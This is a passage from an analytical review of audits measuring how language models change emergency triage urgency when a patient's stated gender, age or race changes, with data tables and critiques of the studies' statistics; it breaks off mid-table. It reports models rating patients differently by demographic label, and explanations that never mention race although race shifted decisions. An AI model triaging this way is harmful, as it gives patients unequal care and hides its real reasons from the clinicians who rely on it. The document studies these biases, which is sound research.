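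| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 7 | 29 | 20 |
| Woman, 25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Man, 38 | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| Woman, 38 | 0 | 30 | 22 |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Man, 65 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Woman, 65 | 27 | 30 | 30 |

Claude sent the 25-year-old man to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and the 25-year-old woman in 6.7%, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The evidence is weaker for Gemini's gap at age 25 (p = 0.011) and GPT's at 38 (p = 0.08).

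However, all 30 answers are about one patient. Wong ran the models at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some variation between runs, so the repeats show how consistently Claude gives that answer to that text. They can't show how often Claude would treat young women differently if the complaint were different or the same headache were described in other words. EQUITRIAGE instead sent thousands of cases once each.

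The size of the gap is also a poor guide to the size of the bias, because when a case is close to the border between two options, a slight change in a model's assessment can switch nearly every run from one to the other. The average severity ratings hardly changed, staying between 7 and 9 for every version and model.

The gap disappears at 65, but 27 to 30 of 30 runs end in the emergency room for both women and men at that age, which leaves almost no room for a difference to show. A triage scale could still reveal one, because a patient who belongs in the emergency room may be ESI 2 or ESI 3.

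### How a diagnosis can lower urgency

Wong calls the mechanism diagnostic substitution. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. One possible cause is idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises for no identifiable reason. IIH affects five to nine women for every man, mostly women of childbearing age, so the model attributes a young woman's symptoms to it. Doctors usually manage IIH through outpatient neurology or eye clinics, so the model recommends an appointment. For a young man, the model still considers a tumour or other mass, which has to be ruled out in the emergency room. IIH is much less common after menopause, so at 65 the model no longer attributes women's symptoms to it, and women and men get the same advice.

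Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation even if IIH is the right diagnosis, because untreated IIH can permanently damage a patient's sight. That argument is plausible, but no clinician reviewed the case, and Wong acknowledges that the study can't show whether the men's or the women's rate is closer to correct. The models also described many of the appointments they recommended for women with phrases like "urgent evaluation".

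Claude's diagnoses for 25-year-old patients fit the mechanism best. It named IIH in every run for both women and men, but it also listed a mass in 29 of the 30 men's runs, and it sent the patient to the emergency room in 29 of the men's runs. Whether Claude lists a mass seems to matter more than whether it lists IIH. For 38-year-old patients, Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of the 30 women's runs and still sent the woman to the emergency room every time, so the diagnosis doesn't lower urgency by itself.

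The diagnoses GPT-5.4-mini named explain only part of the gap. At age 25, it made emergency referrals in 2 of the women's runs and 20 of the men's. The difference in IIH diagnoses was much smaller, with 20 in the women's runs and 16 in the men's. The model mentioned a mass or tumour in 10 of the men's runs and none of the women's, which could account for at most 10 of the men's 18 extra referrals.

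Gemini may be a weaker counterexample than it first appears. It never sent the 25-year-old woman to the emergency room, even though its diagnosis included a mass, lesion or tumour in 26 of her 30 runs. But Wong counted these mentions by keyword, and IIH is also called pseudotumor cerebri. If the search for "tumor" also matched "pseudotumor", some of the 26 runs mentioned only IIH.

Nobody has tested whether the diagnosis causes the lower urgency or only accompanies it. Wong's answer format listed the diagnosis first and the recommended action later. Reversing that order, or asking for the action alone, would be an easy test. If the gap between young women and young men persisted, diagnostic substitution would be at best a partial explanation.

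### How both results can hold

If Wong is right, age matters because a model associates different diagnoses with women of different ages. A headache with blurred vision suggests a less urgent diagnosis for a woman of 25. Another complaint might do the same for a woman of 70, while abdominal pain suggests a more urgent diagnosis for a young woman who could be pregnant. A figure that pools every complaint within an age band averages these effects together.

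That average can hide a bias that affects only a rare complaint. In its youngest age band, Gemini-3-Flash produced about 64 flips against the woman and 70 against the man per thousand pairs, a ratio of 0.91. Suppose ten of those thousand pairs had Wong's symptoms, and the model rated the woman as less urgent than the man in all ten. Those pairs would account for only 10 of the 64 flips, so young women could fare slightly better than young men overall and still be rated less urgent every time they had that particular headache.

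The audits also used different scales and had no models in common, so the complaint may not be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini-3-Flash are separate releases.

Answering this question requires the F/M ratio for each complaint within each age band. Young and Matthews could compute it from answers they already have, but it would be imprecise. Their eight complaint categories and three age bands make 24 cells of about 390 pairs each, and at a flip rate of 12%, each cell would contain about 47 flips. A measured ratio of 2.0 would then have an interval from about 1.1 to 3.7. To narrow that to about 30% either way, they would need around 2,100 pairs per cell, or 50,000 in total. MIMIC-IV-ED has over 400,000 eligible stays to draw from.

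The categories would also have to be narrower. Young and Matthews put headache in the same neurological group as dizziness, fainting, seizures and stroke. DeepSeek's ratio for that group is 3.88, its highest after chest pain, but it's impossible to tell which of those complaints accounts for it or how old the patients were.

A stronger design would change the age as well as the gender, as Wong did, but across many cases. Each vignette would have six versions, for a woman and a man at, say, 28, 55 and 75. The urgency may rightly change with age, so the study would compare the gap between the woman and the man at each age. All six versions would describe the same illness, so a difference in the mix of patients could no longer produce the gradient.

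### Young women and heart attacks

Young and Matthews describe the rising gap in their models as the inverse of the human pattern, in which young women fare worst. For the human pattern, they cite a 1999 study by Viola Vaccarino and colleagues of almost 400,000 heart attack patients in US hospitals. In the study, 16.7% of the women died in hospital, compared with 11.5% of the men. Among patients under 50, the women's death rate was more than twice the men's. The gap narrowed with age and was no longer significant after 74. Differences in medical history, the severity of the heart attack and early treatment explained only about a third of the extra risk.

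More recent data show a similar pattern. *Gender Differences in All-Cause Mortality after Acute Myocardial Infarction* followed 13,104 Korean patients who had heart attacks between 2011 and 2015. Over three years, the younger women had an 84% higher adjusted risk of death than the younger men, and the older women had a 20% lower risk than the older men. However, "younger" meant under 65 for women and under 55 for men, so the women and men being compared were not in the same age range.

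Neither study measured triage. A patient's chance of dying depends on how severe the heart attack is, how long she waits before seeking help and what treatment she gets, and triage affects only some of these. Death rates could differ even if nurses gave young women and young men the same urgency ratings. Vaccarino's patients were also in hospital with a diagnosis, so if a nurse rated a young woman as not urgent and a doctor sent her home with an undetected heart attack, she would be missing from the data unless she came back.

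The patients also differ. EQUITRIAGE's age bands include patients with complaints from back pain to suicidal thoughts, and few emergency patients are having a heart attack. TCTMD's *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race* reports US data in which doctors diagnosed a heart attack in 1.4% of the adults.

The claim that models reverse the human pattern therefore compares different outcomes. Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano lean against older women in the Boston cases, but we can't tell from heart attack deaths whether nurses lean against younger women. EQUITRIAGE's chest pain pairs would be a somewhat closer match to Vaccarino's patients if they were split by age, but the paper doesn't report that split. Wong's headache case is a counterexample to any general claim that models lean against older women, because young women were rated less urgent there.

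### Models trained to imitate nurses

A fair comparison would use the urgency that people assign to women and men of different ages who are otherwise identical. Hospital records can't supply this directly, because women and men arrive with different illnesses. *Detecting Human Bias in Emergency Triage Using LLMs* (Avalos-Fernandez, Cohen and colleagues) analysed the triage levels that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital assigned in 273,151 visits. After adjustment for age and the nurse's sex, men had 19% lower odds than women of getting level 3 instead of the more urgent level 2. They also had 20% higher odds of getting level 5, the least urgent, instead of level 4. The analysis didn't adjust for complaint or test whether the gap between the sexes changed with age.

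Experiments avoid the problem of women and men having different illnesses. Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues describe one by Coisy and colleagues, who gave emergency staff the same chest pain case with different pictures of the patient. Staff gave the case lower priority when the picture showed a woman than when it showed a man. Coisy and colleagues designed the pictures to vary in gender and ethnic appearance but not in age.

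The Bordeaux group then ran a similar experiment on past decisions. They fine-tuned a language model, meaning they trained it further on specific examples, until it reproduced the triage levels that nurses had given. Then they changed the patient's sex in the records and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the model learned the nurses' habits along with their skills, the change is an indirect measure of the nurses' bias.

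*Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025) used four models and found that women got less urgent ratings than men with the same record. The gap was larger when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and smaller when the nurse was more experienced.

A second study, *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), trained a model on half of 144,888 Bordeaux visits and tested it on the other half. The predicted level differed between the male and female versions in 8.4% of pairs, and the female version was rated less urgent 1.1 percentage points more often than the male version. With MIMIC-IV records from Boston, the level differed in 28.2% of pairs and the gap was 2.2 points. The abstract's figure for Bordeaux, 2.1%, which Young and Matthews quote, adds the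 results of changing men to women and women to men. According to the body of the paper, this counts the same contrast twice.

Young and Matthews call the bias in their own models substantially larger than this, but they compare ratios with a difference in percentage points. On a common scale, flips against women outnumber flips against men by 11 per thousand pairs in Bordeaux and 22 in MIMIC-IV, compared with 17 for Gemini and 44 for DeepSeek. The mix of patients differs between the studies, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, of the five models in EQUITRIAGE, only DeepSeek shows a clearly larger bias against women than the models trained on nurses' decisions.

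It is uncertain how much of that comes from the nurses. In the second Bordeaux study, the gap was concentrated in visits where the nurse was a woman and was close to zero where the nurse was a man. This suggests that the bias did not come only from the general text used in the model's original training. A separate model trained only on Bordeaux records was also biased against women. But Guerra-Adames and colleagues fine-tuned their main model only once, and fine-tuning may have exaggerated or distorted what was in the records. They now describe the result as a pattern in documentation, not proof of what nurses do at the bedside, and want clinicians to triage the swapped notes again without knowing the patient's sex.

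Neither study breaks the gap down by age. Inserm's *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), which announced the first study, named age and ethnicity as the team's next subjects, and the second study leaves the interaction of gender with age to future work. The Bordeaux records include every patient's age, so the team could split its existing test pairs into three equal-sized age bands. Each band's surplus would be accurate to within about 0.35 percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap that grows or shrinks by a full point from youth to old age. These results would also be a fairer comparison for EQUITRIAGE's age bands than deaths from heart attacks.

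## Does changing a patient's stated race change the urgency assigned?

Changing a patient's stated race changes the urgency assigned by most models tested with an explicit race label, but usually only slightly. The Black version of a case tends to get a more urgent level than the White version. The most recent audit, from October 2026, found a difference of 0.02 to 0.07 ESI levels. An earlier audit found gaps up to ten times larger, and signs that race and sex interact. But for the four models with the largest gaps, its averages seem to leave out most of the patients.

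### Twelve versions of each patient

EQUITRIAGE changed only gender and hinted at race through first names. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) stated both gender and race explicitly in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. One case begins with a white, 41-year-old woman arriving by ambulance and then lists her vital signs. The researchers rewrote every case for two sexes and six races (White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, American Indian, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander), producing twelve versions of each.

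The cases came from a small open sample of MIMIC-IV-ED, because the researchers could not send the rest of the database to commercial AI services. The sample had 205 cases, of which 190 had enough data to use. These produced 2,280 texts. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 assigned each text an ESI level at temperature 0. The results first appeared in a preprint, *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, April 2025).

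Here are the average ESI levels from two of the models. A lower number is more urgent, and the gap is the men's average minus the women's, calculated before rounding:

| Stated race | GPT-4o-mini: men | Women | Gap | Claude 3 Sonnet: men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.05 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Black | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 2.52 | 0.19 |
| Asian | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.06 | 3.10 | 2.64 | 0.45 |
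| Hispanic | 2.85 | 2.80 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 2.55 | 0.38 |
| American Indian | 2.75 | 2.69 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| Native Hawaiian | 2.55 | 2.38 | 0.17 | 2.86 | 2.60 | 0.26 |

The audit's largest gap between any two identities is in GPT-4o-mini, which assigned Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Lee and colleagues call this nearly a full triage level, but the difference is 0.67, or about two-thirds of a level.

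In Lee's audit, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku rated women as significantly more urgent than men overall, while the other four models showed no significant difference between the sexes. In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek and Gemini-3-Flash tended to rate men as more urgent. The two audits had no models in common, so the disagreement may only mean that the models differ.

### The interaction as a difference of differences

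Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as more urgent than men by 0.45 of a triage level when the text described the patient as Asian, and by 0.10 when it described the patient as White. The interaction is the difference between those two gaps, which is 0.36 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Unlike the differences between racial groups in EQUITRIAGE, this interaction can't be due to a different mix of patients.

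GPT-4o-mini showed the same interaction in reverse. Its gap in favour of women was 0.29 among White patients and 0.06 among Asian patients, a difference of −0.23. Even if both results are real, they don't support a general claim about how language models treat Asian women.

The headline gap of 0.66 between Native Hawaiian women and White men is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects of sex and race, so the two labels do not reinforce each other. Starting from a White man, changing only the sex made the GPT-4o-mini average 0.29 more urgent, and changing only the race to Native Hawaiian made it 0.49 more urgent. Added together, these effects would make the average for Native Hawaiian women 0.78 more urgent than for White men.

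### A test that detects any difference

Lee and colleagues support their claim about intersections with a p-value below 0.01 for "sex × race" in four of the seven models. Statisticians usually read that label as an interaction, but the p-value comes from a Friedman test, which doesn't measure interactions. For each patient, the test ranks the twelve answers by urgency, then checks whether some identities rank higher than others more consistently than expected by chance. A model that moved every Black patient up one level and ignored sex would easily produce a significant result, even though race and sex didn't interact.

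Llama 3.1 70B may be a real example. Its p-value is below 0.01 for race and for the twelve identities together, but 1.00 for sex. Within each racial group, its averages for women and men differ by less than 0.03, so race alone could produce the result for the twelve identities.

The Friedman test could instead be run on the differences between the sexes. For each patient, subtracting the woman's level from the man's within each race gives six differences. A significant result would then mean that the gap between the sexes depends on race. This test needs only the answers that Lee and colleagues already collected.

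Without the individual answers, only a range of p-values can be worked out for Claude 3 Sonnet. Its averages seem to cover 42 patients, as explained below. Across those patients, the women's advantage over the men adds up to 19 levels for the Asian versions and 4 for the White versions, a difference of 15. Suppose the difference was never more than one level for any patient. If it went the same way in 15 patients and was zero in the rest, the p-value would be about 0.00006. If it went one way in 28 patients and the other way in 13, which also leaves 15, the p-value would be about 0.03. That would be weak evidence, because this difference is the largest of 105 possible comparisons (seven models and 15 pairs of races).

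### Are White men always last?

Lee and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that White men are consistently the least preferred group across all models. White men have the least urgent average in Llama and GPT-4o-mini, and they tie with Asian men for least urgent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The least urgent are American Indian men and women in GPT-4o, American Indian men in Claude 3 Haiku, Black men in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Native Hawaiian men in o3-mini. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, White men have the second most urgent average of the twelve groups.

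Some of these rankings mean very little, since Gemini's twelve averages span only 0.08 of a level and none of its three tests was significant. The same is true of o3-mini. These null results also contradict another statement in the journal article, that every model shows significant bias by sex, race or their combination. Lee and colleagues note a few paragraphs later that o3-mini shows none.

### Where did the other patients go?

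The more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini's average for Hispanic men, 2.846, can't come from 190 patients. ESI levels are whole numbers, so an average over 190 patients must be a whole number divided by 190, and the nearest possibilities are 540/190 (2.842) and 541/190 (2.847). However, 185/65 does give 2.846, and the model's other eleven averages also fit 65 patients.

The same check works for every model. The second column below gives the smallest number of patients that fits all twelve averages. The third gives the average level for White patients minus the average for Black patients, so a positive number means the model rated the Black versions as more urgent.

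| Model | Patients that fit | White minus Black | Largest gap between two identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 190 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| o3-mini | 190 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

(Multiples of the smaller numbers would also fit, but only if all twelve sums happened to share a common factor.)

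All the large gaps are in the four models with missing patients. The journal article doesn't mention that their samples were smaller. Failed or unreadable answers could explain the missing patients, in which case the averages cover only the patients who got twelve valid answers.

Another possibility is that the averages for these four models include only patients whose level changed in at least one of the twelve versions. This is a guess, but it would explain why these models' gaps are so much larger. The true gaps would then be smaller, because the patients left out had no gap. Averaged over all 190 patients, GPT-4o-mini's largest gap would fall from 0.66 to 0.23, and Claude 3 Sonnet's interaction from 0.36 to 0.08. The difference between Black and White patients would be between 0.02 and 0.11 in all four models. The p-values would hardly change, because patients who received the same level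 in all twelve versions add nothing to these tests.

So the direction of the race effect in these four models is more reliable than its size. Lee and colleagues could resolve this uncertainty by publishing the number of patients included in each average.

### Black and White versions in teams of models

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, have since measured the race effect with newer models and many more repeated runs. They made five versions of each of 120 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, differing only in the word for the patient's race. Four versions described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, as in "a 47-year-old Black male", and the fifth left race out. They ran five open models on their own machines, so no patient data went to an outside company.

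Wang and colleagues mainly studied teams of five copies of one model. Each copy assesses the patient independently, then goes through two rounds of reading some of the other copies' answers and revising its own. A final request to the model combines the five answers into one decision. They tried four arrangements: every copy reads all the others, each reads its two neighbours on a ring, each reads only the one before it in a chain, or all communication goes through a central copy. They tested five models in each arrangement, for a total of 20 configurations, and ran each configuration three times.

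In all 20, the Black versions got a more urgent level on average. Of the 60 runs, 57 showed a gap in the same direction, three showed no gap, and none gave the White versions a more urgent level on average. The Hispanic and Asian versions also mostly got more urgent levels.

| Model | Flip rate before discussion | Flips with Black version more urgent / White version more urgent | Gap after discussion, in ESI levels |
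|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 / 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8.1% | 93 / 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6% | 99 / 11 | 0.039–0.061 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.3% | 80 / 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 / 26 | 0.025–0.042 |

The flip rate here compares the Black and White versions of a case, using the median of the five copies' first answers. A gap of 0.05 means that, for every hundred patients, the Black versions are rated five levels more urgent in total, for example because five of them are each rated one level more urgent.

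This gap is small, but similar in size to the gender gap in EQUITRIAGE. Before discussion, flips that made the Black version more urgent outnumbered flips that made it less urgent by between 26 and 70 per thousand pairs, depending on the model. In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek's flips against women outnumbered those in their favor by 44 per thousand.

One case is a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. In one run, all five copies of Qwen3 rated the White version ESI 3, while three of the five rated the Black version ESI 2. The remaining two switched to ESI 2 after receiving the other copies' answers, making the team's decision unanimous. Anyone who saw only one version would have no reason to suspect a problem.

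The models' explanations would not help a reader detect an effect of race either. Wang and colleagues repeated one arrangement with Qwen3 and Mistral and asked each copy of the model to explain its answer. The final urgency levels for the two versions differed in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race.

The 20 configurations are not independent tests, though, because they share five models and the same 120 cases. The table counts twelve readings of each case per model, so Llama's 99 flips could come from as few as nine patients. Wang and colleagues give no p-values or confidence intervals and base their argument on the consistent direction of the gaps. That consistency across five models from different developers is good evidence of a real effect on these cases, but a different sample of 120 patients could easily give gaps of a different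 size.

The result also applies only to models given race as an explicit word. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the applicant's name and found no reliable effect.

The study also does not test whether the effect of race differs by sex. Each patient kept the sex in the hospital record, and Wang and colleagues tested changes of sex separately, on a different set of cases and with only one model. They could still use the answers they have to compare the effect of the race label in men and in women, but the comparison would be between different patients.

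Showing the model each patient with all four combinations of race and sex would solve this. If changing the sex moves about 10% of urgency ratings by one level, as in several of the audits, around 630 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a race-sex interaction of 0.05 levels. An interaction of 0.02 levels would require about 3,900 patients for the same chance of detection. Both sample sizes are practical with open models and the full MIMIC-IV-ED database.

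### Urgent or not urgent

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known audit of this kind. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. It then gave nine other models 24 versions of each case, one without any label and 23 with labels for race, income, housing, sexual orientation or gender identity. The models decided whether the patient was urgent, which tests and treatment to give, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

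Triage changed the least of the four decisions. Across all nine models, labelling a patient as Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 (non-urgent) to 1 (urgent), which is fewer than two extra "urgent" answers per hundred cases. Only two of the nine models individually showed a significant difference in triage for any group, and only one, Llama 3.1 70B, showed one by race. The effects on the mental health question were far larger. GPT-4o's average shift from the unlabelled version was 22.2% for that question and 2.3% for triage.

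A two-way choice can miss changes in urgency, because a patient moved from ESI 2 to ESI 3 would often be "urgent" either way. Omar and colleagues also ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of a label from a model's ordinary variation between runs of the same case.

An expanded version of the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes the published differences as consistent across all nine models and robust to correction for multiple tests. However, it groups urgent care with invasive procedures and mental health assessments, and the effects may be much larger in those two categories. The team later repeated the test on GPT-5.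 *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's background at least as much as GPT-4o's.

Omar's work provides little evidence on combined identities in triage. The 2024 version didn't analyse them. Wang and colleagues cite the published version as showing that the effects of several identities can compound, but don't say for which decision. A related study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, used combined labels. Ten models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a Black transgender woman (odds ratio 1.50) or a Black unhoused patient (1.63) than for a patient with no label. But unhoused patients of every race had raised odds, so housing alone may account for the second result. Showing an interaction would require comparing the odds ratio for each combination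 with the effects of each identity on its own.

### Why would models favour Black patients?

Studies of human triage mostly find the opposite, as Vigil and colleagues did in the Veterans Administration. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* also found that Black patients with a substance use disorder were less likely than White patients to be assigned an urgent level, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. If models copied these patterns from their training text, a case should come out less urgent when the patient is described as Black.

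Lee and colleagues suggest that the cause is post-training, the stage in which developers use feedback to make a model helpful and safe after it has learned from large amounts of text. A model that has learned to avoid discriminating against minorities might overcorrect and give them priority even when nothing in the case justifies it. Lee and colleagues cite two papers for this hypothesis, but neither tests triage. One is about aligning models with particular human values, and the other is about models that learn to game their training rewards.

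When Wang and colleagues warned the models about stereotypes and told them to treat all groups equally, the gap in favour of Black patients grew in 17 of the 20 configurations. This fits the idea that training against discrimination contributed to the gap, because the training might have had the same effect as the warning.

Overcorrection in post-training does not explain the treatment of American Indian patients well. They have also faced discrimination in health care, so an overcorrecting model should favour them. Yet GPT-4o rated them the least urgent of the six races, and Claude 3 Haiku rated American Indian men the least urgent of the twelve identities. Native Hawaiian women had the most urgent average rating in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Post-training would have to affect these groups very differently, and nobody has proposed a reason why it would.

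Omar and colleagues offer another explanation, that models have learned society's assumptions from their training text. They suggest, for example, that models associate unhoused and transgender patients too strongly with severe illness. The same could apply to race. Medical writing often mentions that Black Americans have higher rates of high blood pressure, stroke and kidney disease, and a model trained on it might rate the same chest pain as more dangerous in a Black patient. If so, the extra urgency also comes from a stereotype, even though it moves the patient up the queue.

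Comparison with an unlabelled patient can show whether the word "Black" raises the assigned urgency or the word "White" lowers it. Omar and colleagues compared each label this way and found a small increase for Black patients. Lee and colleagues had no unlabelled version. Wang and colleagues did, but their main results compare Black patients only with White ones. In their 60 cases with a recorded ESI level, the models assigned a less urgent level than the nurse in more than a third of decisions, so the level assigned to the White patient may sometimes be the wrong one.

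The post-training hypothesis is easy to test with open models such as Llama 3.1 70B, which has been released both before and after post-training. Researchers could give both versions the same pairs of cases, with a few worked examples so that the earlier version produces an ESI level. If the gap appears only after post-training, Lee and colleagues are probably right, but if the earlier version also shows it, the pretraining text is the more likely source.

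## What do the tests show about Hispanic and Asian patients?

No audit so far shows language models consistently giving Hispanic or Asian patients less urgency than White patients with the same chart. When researchers change only the stated race, models usually rate the Hispanic and Asian versions as slightly more urgent than the White version. Nurses tend to rate Hispanic and Asian patients as less urgent than White patients, clearly for Hispanic patients and only slightly for Asian ones. But the model results come from only a few hundred cases, and only one of the audits that state a patient's race reports Hispanic and Asian women and men separately.

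### How nurses rate Hispanic and Asian patients

In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed 389,835 adult visits in MIMIC-IV-ED, the Boston database behind most of the audits. They matched patients from each group with White patients who had similar complaints, vital signs and pain scores, then compared the odds of getting ESI 1 or 2. They also compared men with women within each group.

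| Patients | Odds of ESI 1 or 2, compared with White patients | Men's odds, compared with women of the same group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 1.17 (1.15–1.20) |
| Black | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) | 1.13 (1.09–1.17) |
| Hispanic | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) | 1.24 (1.17–1.31) |
| Asian | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 1.10 (1.02–1.18) |

If 40 in every 100 White patients got ESI 1 or 2, these odds ratios would mean about 35 in 100 for comparable Hispanic patients and 37 in 100 for Asian patients.

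The gap between men and women is widest for Hispanic patients and narrowest for Asian patients. If the true gap were the same in all four groups, chance would produce a spread this wide about one time in 50. DeepSeek's F/M ratio in EQUITRIAGE was also highest for Hispanic patients, but it was second highest for Asian patients, so the model doesn't simply reproduce the nurses' pattern.

*Patient sex, racial and ethnic disparities in emergency department triage* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared every combination of race and sex with White men, using 186,840 visits to three emergency departments in the southeastern US. It adjusted for age, insurance, complaint and other illnesses. White women were less likely than White men to get ESI 1 or 2, and non-White and Hispanic women were generally the least likely, in all three departments. The pattern didn't change significantly when waits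 were longer, so crowding probably isn't the cause.

By contrast, Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015) found in older Veterans Administration data that the disadvantage for Hispanic patients, like that for Black patients, was larger among men (*Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*).

The clearest separate figures for Asian patients come from Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*. They compared average ESI levels in 249,829 visits to seven hospitals in the northeastern US, for five common complaints. The table shows how much less urgent each group's average was than the White average, in ESI levels:

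| Complaint | Hispanic, all adults | Hispanic, under 50 | Asian, all adults | Asian, under 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chest pain | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Nausea or vomiting | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fall | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Age matters because the median age was 56 for White patients, 39 for Asian patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. Restricting the comparison to people under 50 halves the Hispanic gap for falls, but all five Hispanic gaps remain significant. The Asian gaps are all in the same direction, but only the one for falls among all adults met the study's strict threshold (p < 0.001).

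Age may also inflate Coggan's figures. Coggan and colleagues don't list age among the variables they matched on for triage. In their data, the odds of getting an urgent level were 1.86 times as high for patients in their sixties as for patients under 30.

### Less urgent, but undertriaged?

Nurses may correctly rate a group as less urgent on average, because people who struggle to see a regular doctor may bring milder problems to the emergency department. Correct ratings would then produce a gap like Joseph's. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) raises this problem about observational studies in general and proposes giving nurses identical cases instead.

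The evidence from what happened after triage is conflicting. If nurses often put Hispanic patients at ESI 3 who belonged at ESI 2, Hispanic patients at ESI 3 would be sicker than White patients at that level, and doctors should admit them more often. Coggan and colleagues found the reverse. After adjustment for the assigned level, Hispanic patients' odds of admission were 0.68 times those of White patients, and Asian patients' odds were 0.87 times. Either nurses were not undertriaging these patients, judged by admissions, or doctors were also less ready to admit them. Coggan and colleagues could not adjust these figures for insurance.

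Joseph and colleagues measured doctors' work on each visit in the units US hospitals use for billing. Among chest pain patients at ESI 3, Hispanic patients averaged 3.77 units, Asian patients 3.26 and White patients 3.04. The higher averages look like undertriage, with patients needing more care than their triage level suggested, but doctors may also order more tests when they can't easily talk to the patient.

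The best evidence of real undertriage comes from children. According to *Not all kids are triaged equally*, a page from PECARN, the US research network whose hospitals took part, Hoffmann and colleagues compared triage levels with what happened in 78,411 behavioural health visits. *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, on the education site ALiEM, reports that Hispanic children had 46% higher adjusted odds of undertriage and children from Spanish-speaking families had 31% higher odds. Behavioural health is an unusual area of triage, though. Nurses gave ESI 2 to 83.5% of these children, and overtriage was far more common than undertriage.

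### Hispanic and Asian versions of the same case

Wang and colleagues mainly compared Black and White versions of 120 Boston cases, but they also ran Hispanic and Asian versions. They tested 20 combinations of model and team arrangement, of which 19 rated the Hispanic versions as more urgent on average than the White ones, and 18 rated the Asian versions as more urgent. In the three exceptions, the difference was at most 0.006 of a level.

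Averaging each model's four arrangements shows how much more urgent each version was than the White one, in ESI levels:

| Model | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Phi-4 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.023 |

The gaps run in the opposite direction from the nurses' and are smaller than most of Joseph's gaps for Hispanic patients. They are also small in absolute terms. The average Asian gap is about 0.022 levels, which adds up to fewer than three levels over all 120 patients, so three patients could account for it.

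All three columns subtract the same answers for White patients, so they are not separate pieces of evidence either. If the word "White" made the models rate a few cases as less urgent, the models would appear to favour all three other groups.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) included the unlabelled cases needed to check this. The researchers tested ten open models on 352 children's emergency visits. Each model first gave an ESI level for the plain case. The researchers then added one line of "additional patient context", such as the child's race, language, insurance or housing, and asked again. They instructed the models in the prompt to ignore these details. In this audit, undertriage means that a model gave a less urgent level than it gave the plain case, and overtriage means a more urgent one.

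Aljohani and colleagues break the results down by race and language for only two models, a small general one called Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it that they had fine-tuned on triage cases. Their percentages convert to these numbers of children, out of 352 in each row:

| Added line | Fine-tuned model: less urgent / more urgent | Base model: less urgent / more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 12 / 5 | 31 / 25 |
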